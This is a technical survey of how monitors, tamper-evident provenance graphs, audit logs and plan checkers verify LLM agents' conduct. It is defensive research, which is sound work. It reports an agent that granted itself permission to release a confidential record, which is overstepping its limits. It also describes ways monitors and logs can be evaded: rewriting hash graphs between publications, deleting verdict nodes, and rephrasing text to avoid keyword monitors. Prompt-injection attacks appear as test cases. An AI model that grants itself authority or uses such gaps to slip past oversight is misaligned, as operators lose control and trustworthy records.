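An arrow from an approval to a deletion could mean that the approval came before the deletion, that it was available as input, or that it made a difference. Each claim is stronger than the one before and needs more evidence.

Software can record which events came before others. Timestamps give an approximate order, and vector clocks give Lamport's happened-before order exactly for the messages that carry them.

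The graph can also record what information was available to the model. A language model reads only the text in its input, so the program that assembles that text can log every item in it. This is more precise than recording which messages arrived, because the program might shorten the history and leave out a message such as an approval. But the resulting graph is crowded. If each of 1,000 events stays in the input for all later ones, the graph has 499,500 arrows, and most of them may not matter.

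To find out whether an item affected the model's choice, one has to change the item and run the agent again. Instrumentation can't record this effect directly. Wang and colleagues point out that a model may cite a passage it did not use, so the model's own explanation isn't enough to establish the effect either.

Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, tested a small search agent based on Qwen2.5-7B by deleting each document it had read, one at a time, and replaying the rest of the run. Across 23,322 such tests, the median document made no difference to the final answer, the next search or the number of turns. About 37% helped on a measure that combined the three. A document could help without supporting the answer. For a question about the party of Hawaii's sixth governor, one passage gave only the governor's name, but the agent needed the name for its next search.

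Deleting one item at a time can also miss influence. If the agent reads two copies of the same approval, removing either one changes nothing because the other remains. The simple test failed for Suzy's rock for the same reason.

A single replay is weak evidence because a language model may choose differently the second time even if nothing else has changed. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) therefore repeats a step many times and compares the distribution of outcomes. Repeating an early step also repeats every random choice after it, so an irrelevant early step can seem important. To avoid this, the method picks the latest step at which a new choice still significantly changes the outcome. It found the right step in artificial models with a known cause, but Shah did not cover real tools with side effects. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) restores the state before a chosen step, replaces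 the agent's action and measures how often the run then succeeds. As a control, it subtracts the success rate after replaying the original action. This requires restoring the environment exactly, which is impossible if the agent has already sent a real email.

Reruns aren't needed when ordinary code makes the decision. If the guard from variant D controls the deletion tool, the tool can't run until an approval for that record is visible to the Worker. The approval therefore made a difference by construction, and the software can log that. The log still wouldn't show why the model generated the deletion request.

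## Designs that store verdicts as evidence nodes

The graphs described so far record what an agent did and what information it had, but not what a monitor concluded. If an auditor asks a year later why a monitor reported "violated", someone has to find the formula, the labels and the relevant events again, and by then the formula may have changed. An evidence node avoids this search by storing the verdict with links to the observations it was based on.

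The software project Bardo has specified both parts of such a system. *Temporal Logic Strategy Verification* describes monitors for autonomous trading agents, and *Witness DAG* describes a graph that is meant to hold the monitors' verdicts. Both documents are designs with code fragments. The project plans experiments, such as comparing agents with and without monitors, but reports no results, so for now readers can judge the design only by studying the documents.

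### Monitors for a trading agent

The agents trade in decentralised finance, where programs on a blockchain handle loans and currency exchanges. Bardo already checks each transaction separately, for example against a maximum position size. The monitors are meant to catch failures that build up slowly. In one case from the specification, an agent held a falling position for 437 ticks, or about 14 hours, and lost 40% of its funds, although every decision to hold passed its own check. A tick is one cycle of observing, deciding and acting.

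At the end of each tick, the monitor reduces the agent's situation to a few values, such as the current loss and the age of each position, and advances every formula by one step. The specification lists forty rules, and half of them have the shape

G(trigger → F≤N response)

where F≤N means "now or within the next N ticks". One example requires that after a loss of more than 10%, the loss falls below 5% within 100 ticks. The agent can't make the market recover, so a violation of this rule doesn't by itself show that the agent made a mistake.

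Each rule has a severity. A "soft" violation makes the agent give the problem more attention, and a "hard" one is supposed to abort the current action. Aborting contradicts another passage, which states that temporal monitors never block anything. It also wouldn't work as described, because the monitor runs in step nine of each tick, after the agent executes its trades in step seven.

Before a large trade, Bardo also checks CTL formulas on a tree of simulated futures. Starting from the current state, it applies the proposed trade under five market scenarios (rising, falling, flat, volatile and short of buyers) and repeats this to a depth of about five ticks. A depth of five gives 5⁵ = 3,125 end states. The checker tests whether the safety rules hold on all paths and whether any path reaches an unrecoverable state. The project estimates that this takes about 21 milliseconds.

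A favourable verdict from this check means only that nothing unrecoverable happens within five ticks (ten minutes, at two minutes per tick) under these five scenarios. The loss that took 437 ticks is far beyond this depth, and a tree that deep would have 5⁴³⁷ end states. In Rensink's terms, each state counts as closed only on the assumption that no sixth scenario exists. The evidence for such a verdict therefore has to include the scenarios and the depth.

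### A graph protected by hashes

The Witness DAG (directed acyclic graph, whose arrows never form a loop) replaces an older log in which the agent's decisions formed a single chain. The chain could prove that the agent sold ether before it bought something else, but not which observations led to the sale. The graph has five types of node.

| Node type | Example | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The current price of ether | nothing |
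| Prediction | Ether will fall 3% in ten ticks | observations, learned knowledge |
| Decision | Sell 10 ether | predictions |
| Outcome | The sale went through, and ether fell 2.7% | decisions |
| Learned knowledge | A certain strategy fails in flat markets | predictions, outcomes |

An arrow means "was used to produce", which records only that the agent had the information as input.

Each node v carries two hashes. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same value. With the hash function BLAKE3, and with ‖ for joining pieces of data, the two hashes are

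- content hash: h(v) = BLAKE3(type ‖ timestamp ‖ content)
- commitment hash: c(v) = BLAKE3(h(v) ‖ c(p₁) ‖ … ‖ c(pₙ))

where p₁ to pₙ are the nodes with arrows into v, sorted by their hashes. Suppose a price observation led to a prediction and the prediction to a sale. If someone later changes the price, the observation's content hash no longer matches, and a correct recalculation changes the commitment hashes of all three nodes. An auditor who kept the sale's old commitment hash can therefore detect the edit. This property is called tamper evidence, because it reveals changes without preventing them.

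Checking the hashes reveals an edit only if the auditor has a hash from before the edit. Otherwise, whoever changed the price could recompute all the later hashes, and the graph would look consistent. Bardo therefore publishes a hash on a blockchain, by default every 720 ticks, which is once a day at two minutes per tick. An operator who changes an observation an hour after it enters the graph may have most of a day to recompute everything before the next publication.

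The specification lets the agent publish either the most recent node's hash or the hash of an artificial root with arrows from every node that has no outgoing arrow. The published code tracks only the most recent node, whose hash covers that node and its ancestors. A verdict will often have no outgoing arrows because no later node uses it. Someone could then delete a "violated" verdict without changing the published hash, so a graph that stores verdicts needs the artificial root.

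The function "verify" checks only one node, although according to the specification it detects tampering anywhere in the chain behind that node. It recomputes the node's hashes using the node's stored copies of its parents' hashes, so if someone changes the price observation, it still returns "true" for the sale. To check the whole chain, an auditor would have to run "verify" on every ancestor and also look for missing ancestors, because the function that collects them silently skips any it can't find.

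A hash cannot show that an observation was true. If a faulty price feed reports 3,201 dollars when the real price is 2,800, the graph preserves the false price. Bardo proposes to detect hallucinated decisions by looking for decisions with no observation among their ancestors, but a decision based on an invented price would pass this test if the price were stored as an observation. An auditor can compare blockchain data with an independent copy of the blockchain, but an approval that arrived by email may have no such copy.

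To save space, the agent by default discards the content of observations after seven days but keeps their hashes. After that, nobody can check whether the label or the verdict was right unless someone else kept a copy of the observation, which the hash can confirm is genuine.

### Where the verdicts go

The specification states that verdicts become nodes linked to the observations that triggered them. But none of the five node types represents a verdict, and neither the code nor the database design adds one that does. A verdict type would be easy to add, but it is harder to decide which observations to link to each verdict, since the monitor doesn't identify them.

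When the monitor detects a violation, it stores the rule's name, its severity, a tick number and a copy of the most recent states, but not the formula. If someone later changes the loss limit from 10% to 15% without renaming the rule, readers can't tell which limit an old violation refers to.

The copied states may not contain the event that started the deadline. According to the specification, a rule with a five-tick deadline needs only five stored states. But if the trigger occurs at tick 10, the deadline covers six states, from tick 10 to tick 15. If the monitor reports the violation at tick 15 and copies the last five states, it stores ticks 11 to 15 and leaves out the trigger. A longer window would include the trigger, but the recovery rule's window holds 200 states, and the record doesn't identify which ones matter.

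### A tracker that accepts late responses

Bardo uses special code for rules with deadlines, since they are so common. At each tick, the tracker goes through four steps.

1. If the trigger occurs, add a deadline N ticks from now.
2. If the response occurs, delete all open deadlines and report "satisfied".
3. If the current tick is later than the oldest deadline, report "violated".
4. Otherwise, report "inconclusive" if any deadline is open and "satisfied" if none is.

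Suppose N is 3, the trigger occurs at tick 10 and the response comes at tick 14. The response is one tick late, so the run violates the rule. Working through the code by hand gives the following results.

| Tick | Event | Tracker's verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | trigger | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| 11, 12 | none | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| 13 | none | inconclusive | violated |
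| 14 | response | satisfied | violated |

At tick 13 the deadline has arrived without a response, so the violation is final, but step 3 waits for a later tick. At tick 14, step 2 accepts the late response and deletes the deadline before step 3 can check it. Changing "later than" to "at or later than" in step 3 would give the correct verdict at tick 13 if the monitor receives every tick. The tracker would still report "satisfied" at tick 14, because it deletes a deadline after reporting the violation. To keep the verdict final, it has to store the violation. If ticks can go missing, it should also check for expired deadlines before it accepts a response.

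The tracker's "satisfied" has the wrong meaning here too. It means only that no response is currently due, but under the three-valued semantics that Bardo adopts, a rule of this shape never receives that verdict.

A related function is supposed to warn the agent as a deadline approaches, for example when 80% of the time has passed. It should divide the time elapsed by the time allowed, but the code divides by the tick number of the deadline. If a trigger at tick 1,000 has a limit of 100 ticks, the result at tick 1,090 should be 0.9. The code gives 90/1,100, or about 0.08, so the warning would never come.

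These mistakes are easy to correct, and testing would probably reveal them. They matter here because the graph would protect a wrong verdict just as well as a right one. The hashes would prove only that the tracker reported "satisfied" at tick 14 and that nobody had changed the report since. To find the error, a reader would have to recompute the verdict from the trigger, the response and the exact rule.

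### A complete evidence node

The following evidence node is an illustration, not an existing format. It records the violation in variant B, where the agent deletes record 17 using an approval for record 12.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Rule | "Approved deletions", version 2: G ∀r. (delete(r) → O approve(r)), where O excludes the present event |
| Run | Case 4081, events e1 to e5 |
| Labelling | Script version 3, with its hash. delete(r) is a call to the database's delete function, and approve(r) is a reply from the approval service. In both cases, r comes from the field "record" |
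| Monitor state before e5 | Approved records: {12} |
| Verdict | Violated, for r = 17 |
| Deciding event | e5 |
| Justifying observations | e5 has the label delete(17). None of e1 to e4 has the label approve(17), and e4 has the label approve(12) |
| Completeness claim | The log has entries 1 to 5 without a gap, and the approval service's own records for this case contain only the approval of record 12 |
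| Hashes | A content hash of all the fields above, and a commitment hash that also covers e1 to e5 |

The completeness claim is needed because part of the evidence is that something did not happen. The note about O specifies whether an approval that arrived at the same time as the deletion would count.

A reader who doubts the verdict can recompute it.

1. Recompute the hashes of the five events and of the node, and compare the node's commitment hash with a copy that someone else has held since before the dispute.
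2. Check that the log has no gaps, and ask the approval service for its own records.
3. Run the labelling script on the original events. It should give no label for e1 to e3, approve(12) for e4 and delete(17) for e5.
4. Start the monitor with an empty set of approved records. The first three events leave the set empty, and e4 adds 12. At e5 the monitor looks for 17, doesn't find it and reports a violation.
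5. Compare the result with the stored state and verdict.

On a run of a million events, a reader could save time by starting step 4 from the monitor state in an earlier evidence node. The result would then depend on that state, and if that state wrongly left out record 17, the recomputation would repeat the mistake.

Different faults show up at different steps, and one of them doesn't show up at all.

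| Fault | How a reader can find it |
|---|---|
| Someone edits e4 after the hash is published | The hashes in step 1 don't match |
| The log lost an approval for record 17 | The approval service's records in step 2 contain it |
| Someone entered a wrong label by hand | The script in step 3 gives a different label |
| The labelling script reads the wrong field | Only by reading e4 itself |
| The monitor has a bug | A separately written monitor gives a different result in step 4 |
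| The approval service stored the wrong record number | Not from the evidence node |

The node for a satisfied rule can be smaller. A monitor can never confirm the whole rule, so a system that stored only final verdicts on whole rules would store nothing about a compliant agent, and it is more useful to store one node for each deletion. The deletion of record 17 complied with the rule because e4 approved that record. No missing entry could change this, so the node needs links only to e4 and e5, and no completeness claim. Under the stricter rule, which requires a fresh approval for every deletion, the node would again have to claim that no deletion of record 17 is missing between e4 and e5.

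These nodes fit into the provenance graph of Wang and colleagues. The check is a step that used the rule and the five events and generated the verdict, and the software that runs the monitor can log the step, its inputs and its output. "Support" edges normally require someone's judgement, but here a program can derive them from the formula. In the ordinary run, for example, the check used all five events, but only e4 and e5 support the verdict.

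### Marking a verdict as a guess

Labelling is easy in this example because the approval service sends a record number. Suppose instead that a manager replies by email, "Fine, go ahead with the Miller file", and a language model labels this as approval of record 17. The label approve(17) is then a guess, and so is any verdict that depends on it.

Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, mark such verdicts as "presumably satisfied" or "presumably violated". These values come from the four-valued semantics RV-LTL, where "presumably" means that later events could change the verdict. In their system, it instead means that the verdict depends on a heuristic. They can safely reuse the word because all their rules concern the past or the present state, so later events never change a verdict. They point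 out that a rule about the future would need both kinds of uncertainty. An evidence node should therefore store them in separate fields.

Tests of the idea used simulated agents for military planning, including one that organises medical evacuations. Three monitors check each tool call before it takes effect. One checks locations, one checks order and timing, and one checks the content of texts. The combined verdict is the worst of the three, and the system records which monitors determined it.

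In one scenario, an aircraft flies under a protective medical marking. The agent changes the cargo list so that its free text mentions ammunition, then sends the aircraft across the front line. Each step is acceptable alone. The location monitor determines that the rule now applies, and two other monitors detect the marking and the ammunition. The stored reason lists all three monitors, which is more informative than a refusal without a reason. It doesn't identify the events, though, so an auditor still has to find the entry that mentions ammunition.

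The main test used nine attacks and nine harmless runs for each of two military tasks. Both tasks gave the same results.

| Monitors in use | Attacks that succeeded, out of nine |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Any one of the three | 7 |
| Any two | 3 to 5 |
| All three, refusing only definite violations | 1 |
| All three, also refusing presumed violations | 0 |

No combination of monitors refused a harmless run. One attack still succeeded against all three monitors. In that attack, only a record's wording indicated that it was confidential, so the verdict was "presumably violated". The default policy sends such cases to a human operator instead of refusing them.

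Nine attacks are too few to establish a rate, so Kekatos and colleagues also generated 400 random variations for each task. The full system missed no attacks (the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is 0% to 1.8%) and again refused no harmless runs. The variations also exposed a bug the original tests had missed, in which the monitor refused all 33 legitimate requests of one type.

A planning program then acted freely in 400 simulated missions. It broke a rule in 77% of missions without the monitors and in none with them. With the monitors, it delivered the patient's record in 85% of missions instead of 100%, because the rest had no permitted destination within reach. In a smaller test, the language model Llama 3.2 3B received input containing malicious instructions. It reached a forbidden state in 6 of 12 runs without the monitors and in none of 12 with them.

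This is good evidence that the three monitors catch different things, but weaker evidence about how they handle unfamiliar attacks, because the same team wrote the attacks and the rules. The "presumably" values are also of limited use, because the text monitor searches for a fixed list of words and has no measured error rate. A "presumed" violation could be 95% or 55% likely. An attacker could also avoid the list by rephrasing the text.

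Kekatos and colleagues also found that their agent, which had access to the tool that grants permissions, granted itself permission to release a record and then released it. This satisfied the temporal rule because the permission came before the release. They fixed the problem by recording who issued each permission and ignoring those from the agent itself. For the same reason, approve(r) in the evidence node above has to come from the approval service, and the service has to refuse requests in which the agent poses as a manager.

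### Degrees of belief

A single mark for "guess" treats a near-certain label and a doubtful one alike. Herd, Kelly and Stolle, in *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL*, replace true and false with an opinion made up of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. From r observations in favour of a statement and s against it, the opinion is

b = r/(r + s + W), d = s/(r + s + W), u = W/(r + s + W)

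where W, usually 2, controls how fast uncertainty shrinks as evidence comes in. A fourth number, the base rate a, is the probability one would assume without evidence, and the expected probability is b + a·u.

Unlike a plain probability, an opinion distinguishes a lack of evidence from conflicting evidence. With no evidence about the Miller file, the opinion is (0, 0, 1). With 49 observations in favour and 49 against, it is (0.49, 0.49, 0.02). If the base rate is 0.5, the expected probability is 0.5 in both cases. An auditor would look for more evidence in the first case and for the source of the disagreement in the second.

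Subjective LTL also changes the temporal operators. To evaluate "always safe", the monitor merges the opinions about "safe" from successive events and compares the result with a threshold. Herd and colleagues tried this on artificial sequences of 80 opinions. In one of them, belief in "safe" was high, dropped briefly, as it might after a camera error, and then recovered. With a belief threshold of 0.8, "always safe" was satisfied under two methods of merging the opinions and refuted under a third. They consider this flexibility useful because a designer can choose how much a brief disturbance should count. But it also means an auditor can't reproduce the verdict unless the evidence node records the merging method and the threshold.

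Merging is unsuitable for a rule such as "no deletion without approval". Suppose an agent makes 99 approved deletions and then an unapproved one, and each counts as one observation. Cumulative merging, which adds up the evidence, gives a disbelief in the rule of 1/(99 + 1 + 2), or about 1%. No sensible threshold would flag that as a violation, even though the rule allows no exceptions. The language also has no until operator, so it can't express P1 directly. It is better to attach the opinions in an evidence node to uncertain labels, such as approve(17) in the email, and keep the rule in ordinary temporal logic.

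### An audit log with a proof

The methods above help only if the system stores a record for every decision. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, proves this for a design called Agentic Redux. Agents in this design can't change shared data. They send proposals to a central program, which handles them one at a time:

1. It computes the state that the proposal would produce.
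2. It tests this state against a list of invariants, conditions that must always hold.
3. At the first failure, it rejects the proposal or passes it to a human, depending on the invariant.
4. If every invariant holds, it adopts the new state.

Each decision adds one entry to the log. The entry contains an identifier, the time, the action and the outcome ("approved", "rejected" or "escalated"). If the program didn't approve the action, the entry also names the invariant that failed and gives a message.

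The audit log integrity theorem states that, whatever the agents propose, every decision adds exactly one entry with the correct action, time and outcome. Every entry for a refusal names an invariant that failed. No other step of the program adds an entry, and no step changes or removes an existing one. The proof goes through the possible steps one by one, and a language model wrote most of it under Sterling's direction. A second theorem guarantees that the system never reaches a state that breaks an invariant if it starts in one that satisfies them all.

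An invariant can refer only to the current state, so a rule about order needs a state that includes some history. For deletions, the state could contain a set of approved records and a set of deleted records, and the invariant would be that every deleted record is in the approved set. In variant B, the proposed state would have 17 in the deleted set and only 12 in the approved set. The program would reject the deletion, and the log entry would name the invariant.

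The entry for an approved action is less useful. Sterling's introduction describes it as containing the new state and a proof that the invariants hold, but the formal definition includes only the identifier, the time, the action and the word "approved". Because the program is deterministic, an auditor can still reconstruct the reason for the approval by replaying all the approved actions from the initial state and testing the invariants on each resulting state. This requires the initial state and the exact version of the program, so a complete record would have to link to both.

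The theorem describes what the program does, so it doesn't apply to an administrator who edits the log file, and the entries contain no hashes that would reveal such an edit. Hashes would reveal changes to existing entries but can't ensure that the program wrote an entry for each decision, so the two methods would work well together. Neither would stop an agent that can add records to the approved set, because the invariant would then hold.

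### What tamper evidence costs

In *VCAUSE*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the overhead of protecting a large causal graph. Their system is for investigating attacks on company computers, not for AI agents. Each computer sends its log of processes, files and network connections to a cloud service, which builds a graph from it. A security administrator can then ask what led to a suspicious file and what the file affected. The cloud service might be compromised, so it has to send a proof with each answer.

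Every node has one hash that covers the paths leading into it, much like the commitment hash in the Witness DAG, and another that covers the paths leading out. If an approval turns out to be forged, an auditor can use its outgoing hash to check that the service has listed every deletion that relied on it. With incoming hashes alone, the service could omit a deletion without the auditor noticing. However, each new event can change the outgoing hashes of all its ancestors, up to 2^L of them for paths of length L. Song and colleagues therefore divide the graph into small trees, so that a new event changes only a few hashes.

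| What they measured | Added cost |
|---|---|
| Running time of web servers and computing benchmarks on the monitored computers | 0.10% to 0.35% |
| Time for the cloud to answer "what did this affect?" | 3.36% |
| Time for the cloud to answer "what led to this?" | 8.92% |
| Storage, for logs from 1,000 computers in a company network | 6.98% |
| Storage, for logs of web browsing in a laboratory | 19.81% |

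The paper's summary gives only the 3.36% figure for the cloud, but 8.92% is more relevant to an auditor who wants to trace a verdict back to its observations. The absolute times are small. Recording 25 million events took 119 seconds, or about 5 microseconds each, and producing a proof that covered 100,000 nodes took 49 milliseconds.

An extra 5 microseconds per event would not noticeably slow an agent that waits several seconds for each reply from a language model. The storage percentages are harder to apply to agents, because an agent's messages are usually longer than the entries in a system log. A hash has a fixed size, so it may add proportionally less storage to an agent's log.

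The protection begins only when a computer signs a hash of its current graph and sends it to the cloud. Song and colleagues rely on other tools to keep the log safe until then. In their tests with running applications, each computer sent a signed hash after every 1,000 events. Signing less often let the system process more events per second but left the newest events unverifiable for longer. The signed hash and its accompanying data total about 108 bytes. An agent that makes a few hundred tool calls a day could send one to an independent server after every call. An operator would then no longer have most of a day to rewrite the graph, which Bardo's default setting allows.

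## Experiments that check plans before the agent acts

An evidence node can show that an agent deleted a record without approval, but only after the record is gone. If the agent writes its plan first, a checker can reject the deletion before the agent calls any tool. A plan written as a program can contain branches and loops, so it describes many runs rather than the single run described by a list of actions. A model checker can examine all of these runs, so it can also decide CTL rules about what remains possible, which a monitor usually can't decide from the runs it observes.

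Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, built such a checker for plans that a language model writes in Python.

### From a program to a finite model

CaMeLoT extends CaMeL, a Google DeepMind defence against prompt injection. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text the agent will read. CaMeL uses two language models. A privileged model writes the plan from the user's request. A quarantined model, which has no access to tools, extracts data from untrusted text, such as an address from an email. CaMeL then runs the plan and checks each tool call using a record of where every value came from and who may read it. Because CaMeL checks one call at a time, it can't easily enforce a rule such as "resolve or escalate every ticket before you finish".

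CaMeLoT adds a check between writing the plan and running it.

1. It parses the program and extracts the tool calls, assignments, branches and loops.
2. It assigns each value an origin. From most to least trusted, the origins are a constant in the plan, the user, an untrusted tool and the quarantined model. A value computed from several others takes the least trusted of their origins.
3. It turns each point of the program into a state. At a branch, the model can go either way. At a loop, it can go round again or leave.
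4. It labels each state with the tool that the plan calls there, the origins of that call's arguments, and the tools that the plan has already called.
5. It runs the model checker nuXmv on the CTL rules that concern the tools in the plan.
6. If a rule fails, nuXmv returns a counterexample. CaMeLoT describes it in words to the privileged model, which writes a new plan. This repeats until a plan passes or the allowed number of repairs runs out.

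Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a plan for sending Bob a message. In slightly simplified form, it is:

```
messages = read_channel("general")
email = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", messages)
send_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

The program has no branches, so the model is a single chain of five states.

| State | Step of the plan | What the labels record |
|---|---|---|
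| s_INIT | None yet | Nothing |
| s0 | Read the channel | The messages are untrusted |
| s1 | Extract the address | The address comes from the quarantined model, so it is tainted |
| s2 | Send the message | The plan calls send_message with a tainted recipient |
| s_DONE | End | The plan is finished |

The rule AG(call_send_message → recipient_trusted) means the plan never sends a message to an untrusted recipient. The plan violates this rule at s2, and the counterexample is the path from s_INIT to s2.

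The checker rejects the plan because an attacker could have posted a false address in the channel, though the address there may well be correct. A good repair would be to look Bob up in a trusted address book. But the privileged model could also invent an address and write it into the plan, and CaMeLoT would accept that plan because it treats constants as trusted.

### Results on existing tasks and hand-made plans

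Nikolaou and colleagues measured how much of CaMeL's protection CaMeLoT can provide before the plan runs. They wrote CTL rules to match CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo, a set of test tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office software. The rules fully covered 22 of the policies. The other six depend on facts that are unknown until the plan runs, such as who has access to a shared file.

They then ran both systems on all 97 AgentDojo tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the planner.

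| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Passed under both systems | 42 |
| Failed under both, because the permitted plan did not do what the user wanted | 22 |
| Blocked by both | 17 |
| Passed only under CaMeLoT | 9 |
| Passed only under CaMeL | 7 |

Excluding the 22 failures, CaMeL and CaMeLoT agreed on 59 of 75 tasks. Most of the 16 disagreements arose because CaMeL blocked a plan based on facts available only at run time. Six of the seven tasks that passed only under CaMeL were office tasks. In those tasks, whether a value can be trusted often depends on details such as who wrote a calendar entry, and CaMeLoT marks a value as tainted whenever the plan alone is not enough to determine this.

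These runs contained no attacks, so the 17 tasks that both systems blocked were ordinary requests. The experiment shows how closely CaMeLoT matches CaMeL, including in blocking requests it should allow, but not how many attacks CaMeLoT would stop. Nikolaou and colleagues also switched off repair, except when a plan used an unsupported Python operation, so the results don't show how often a counterexample leads to a better plan.

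Another experiment tested rules that go beyond CaMeL's checks on single calls. The agent works in a security operations centre, where it investigates alerts and can cut a computer off from the network. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules, one safe plan and seven unsafe plans, one for each rule. For example, one unsafe plan isolates the computer without requesting approval, and another opens a ticket and never closes it. CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL that tracks only untrusted data caught just the one that blocks an internet address that came from the quarantined model.

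Hand-made plans can show that the extraction, the rules and the model checker work together on known faults, but not how often real agents write plans with those faults. With only one safe plan, they also provide little evidence about false alarms. The comparison with CaMeL was bound to be one-sided because Nikolaou and colleagues deliberately chose rules that CaMeL can't express. In a small follow-up, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the plans from requests designed to produce bad ones, such as an instruction to skip the approval because time was short. CaMeLoT caught the bad plan in all four tests.

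The safe plan also shows a weakness in the rules. It requests approval and then isolates the computer without checking the answer. This satisfies the rule for "human approval before strong action" because the rule's label records only that the plan has called the approval tool. If a human refused, the agent would still isolate the computer unless that tool stopped the plan.

Small tests can't reliably rank methods. In a comparison on 15 agent scenarios, LTL checks of complete recorded runs were 86.67% accurate and separate checks before and after each action were 80.00% accurate, a difference of one scenario.

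### Which rules need CTL

Nikolaou and colleagues say that a linear temporal logic would have been enough for the examples in their paper. This is true of the seven security rules but not of all the rule templates they use for users' requests. The table lists eight of the ten templates. In it, "a" means that the plan calls tool a now, "b" means the same for tool b, and "a_called" means that the plan has already called tool a.

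| Requirement | CTL template | LTL equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Some run reaches a | EF a | none |
| Every run reaches a | AF a | F a |
| b happens only after a | AG(b → a_called) | G(b → a_called) |
| No b until a, and a does happen | A[¬b U a_called] | ¬b U a_called |
| b eventually follows a | AG(a → AF b) | G(a → F b) |
| After a, b remains possible | AG(a → EF b) | none |
| After a, b never happens | AG(a → AG ¬b) | G(a → G ¬b) |
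| b never comes immediately after a | AG(a → AX ¬b) | G(a → X ¬b) |

Of the remaining two templates, one limits the plan to a list of permitted actions, and the other requires some condition to hold whenever the plan calls a certain tool. Both are simple "always" rules that LTL can express.

Only the two templates with E ("on some path") lack an LTL equivalent. An LTL checker can still test EF a indirectly by checking whether G ¬a holds on every run. If it doesn't, some run reaches a. This method doesn't work for "after a, b remains possible", which needs CTL and has the same form as P3 (restoration remains possible after every deletion).

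Nikolaou and colleagues wrote 20 test cases, each with a correct plan and a faulty one, and CaMeLoT judged all 40 plans correctly. Four of the cases used the template EF a, and two used the template "after a, b remains possible".

One request in their paper asks the agent to check recent bank transactions and change the password if something looks suspicious. An "every run" rule would be wrong here because the agent should often leave the password alone. CaMeLoT therefore uses

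AG(call_get_transactions → EF call_update_password)

The formula requires only that a password change be possible and omits the condition for making it. It therefore rejects a plan that never changes the password, but accepts one that always changes it, and even one that changes it only when nothing looks suspicious.

### False alarms and false passes

CaMeLoT's model also omits the conditions in the plan itself. If the program contains "if approved, delete the record", the model allows either branch whether or not approval was given. It therefore includes every run the program can produce, plus some it can't.

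For rules about all runs, these extra runs can cause false alarms. Suppose a plan contains a loop that resolves each ticket in a list, and the rule requires the plan to resolve a ticket eventually. The model includes a run that leaves the loop before resolving the first ticket. If the list always contains a ticket, this run can't happen, but it still makes the rule fail.

The model also includes a run that stays in the loop forever and never reaches the steps after it, although a Python loop over a finite list always ends. Taken literally, this means that AF done ("the plan always finishes"), one of CaMeLoT's own example rules, fails for any plan with a reachable loop. A fairness condition, which Clarke and colleagues introduced for this kind of problem, would exclude runs that never leave a loop, but not the run that skips the loop entirely. nuXmv supports such conditions, but Nikolaou and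 colleagues don't describe using one. Their tests of "eventually" rules in the security scenario avoided both problems because the safe plan had no loops.

False alarms waste time but are otherwise safe, because an "all runs" rule that holds in the larger model also holds for the program, provided the labels are right. For the two templates with E, however, extra runs can make a faulty plan pass. Suppose the banking agent's plan changes the password only if the number of transactions is negative. That never happens, but the model allows either branch, so it contains a run that changes the password, and the rule holds in the model. CaMeLoT's "satisfied" verdict is therefore least reliable for the templates that need CTL.

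### Plans that keep their conditions

A more detailed model can avoid many of these errors. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) also checks plans before the agent calls any tool, but its model keeps the branch conditions and the data. It uses Dafny, a program verifier, instead of a temporal-logic model checker.

In their example, an airline agent has to cancel a reservation. The plan looks up the reservation, calculates how many hours ago the customer booked it, and cancels it if the answer is at most 24. The airline also requires the agent to check first that the customer hasn't already flown any part of the trip. The rule is that for every cancellation c there is an earlier check c′ with

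- the same reservation number in c and c′, and
- the result "true", meaning that the customer hasn't flown.

The verifier steps through the plan and tracks what must be true at each point. It adds what the tool guarantees about its result after each tool call, and the branch condition after each branch. It also logs the calls along each path, with their arguments and results, and tests the rule against that log at the end of the path. The example plan never checks whether the customer has flown, so the verifier rejects it and the planner has to add that check.

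A deletion rule similar to the first-order version of P1 would detect the wrong record in variant B. If the rule also required the answer "yes", it would reject a plan that requests approval but ignores the reply.

He and colleagues tested the system on 207 tasks with four language models. It broke none of the formal rules, while the other methods complied on at most 93% of tasks. The perfect score doesn't depend on the plan check, because a monitor also blocks any call that would break a rule while the plan is running, and the tests measured compliance against those same rules. More informatively, the agent completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as with the best alternative. After a blocked call, the agent can return to the plan for another way to finish. When the planner can't produce a fully verified plan within the allowed attempts, the system uses the best partly verified one.

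Checking large plans may be harder. Dantas and colleagues found no study that applied model checking to realistic long tasks, such as software repairs with hundreds of actions. The difficulty depends on how many states the program can reach as well as its length. A program with 300 points and 40 yes-or-no labels can have up to 300 × 2⁴⁰ states. A straight list of actions reaches few of them because each point has only one possible history, but branches and loops can produce many combinations of label values.

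Simple rules on fixed workflows are much easier to check. *Agentproof* (2026) extracts the workflow graph a developer has built in one of four common agent frameworks and checks it before deployment. All 15 of its temporal rules are safety properties, and checking took less than a second even for graphs with 5,000 nodes. The check covers the routes the developer has laid out, but not a plan that a language model generates for a new request.

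### Translating written rules into formulas

All these checkers need formal rules, but organisations usually write their policies in English. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that existing systems typically translate the policies with a single language-model call and don't validate the result. It proposes a strict test, under which a translation is correct only if the text and the formula permit and forbid the same actions in every state the system can reach. The test is hard to apply when a policy uses a word such as "sensitive", whose meaning depends on context.

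Language models could already write plausible temporal formulas in 2024. In *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification*, Cohen and Peled gave GPT-4 thirty English sentences to translate into past-time LTL, and it got 28 right. GPT-3.5 got 13 right with the same instructions. They also had GPT-4 write complete monitors for 15 of the sentences and compared each with an established tool on 1,000 random runs. They report an accuracy of 94.34%, which is probably a share of the individual verdicts, since no share of 15 monitors gives that figure. GPT-4 also tested its own monitors. It judged 11 of the 15 correctly and wrongly rejected the other four.

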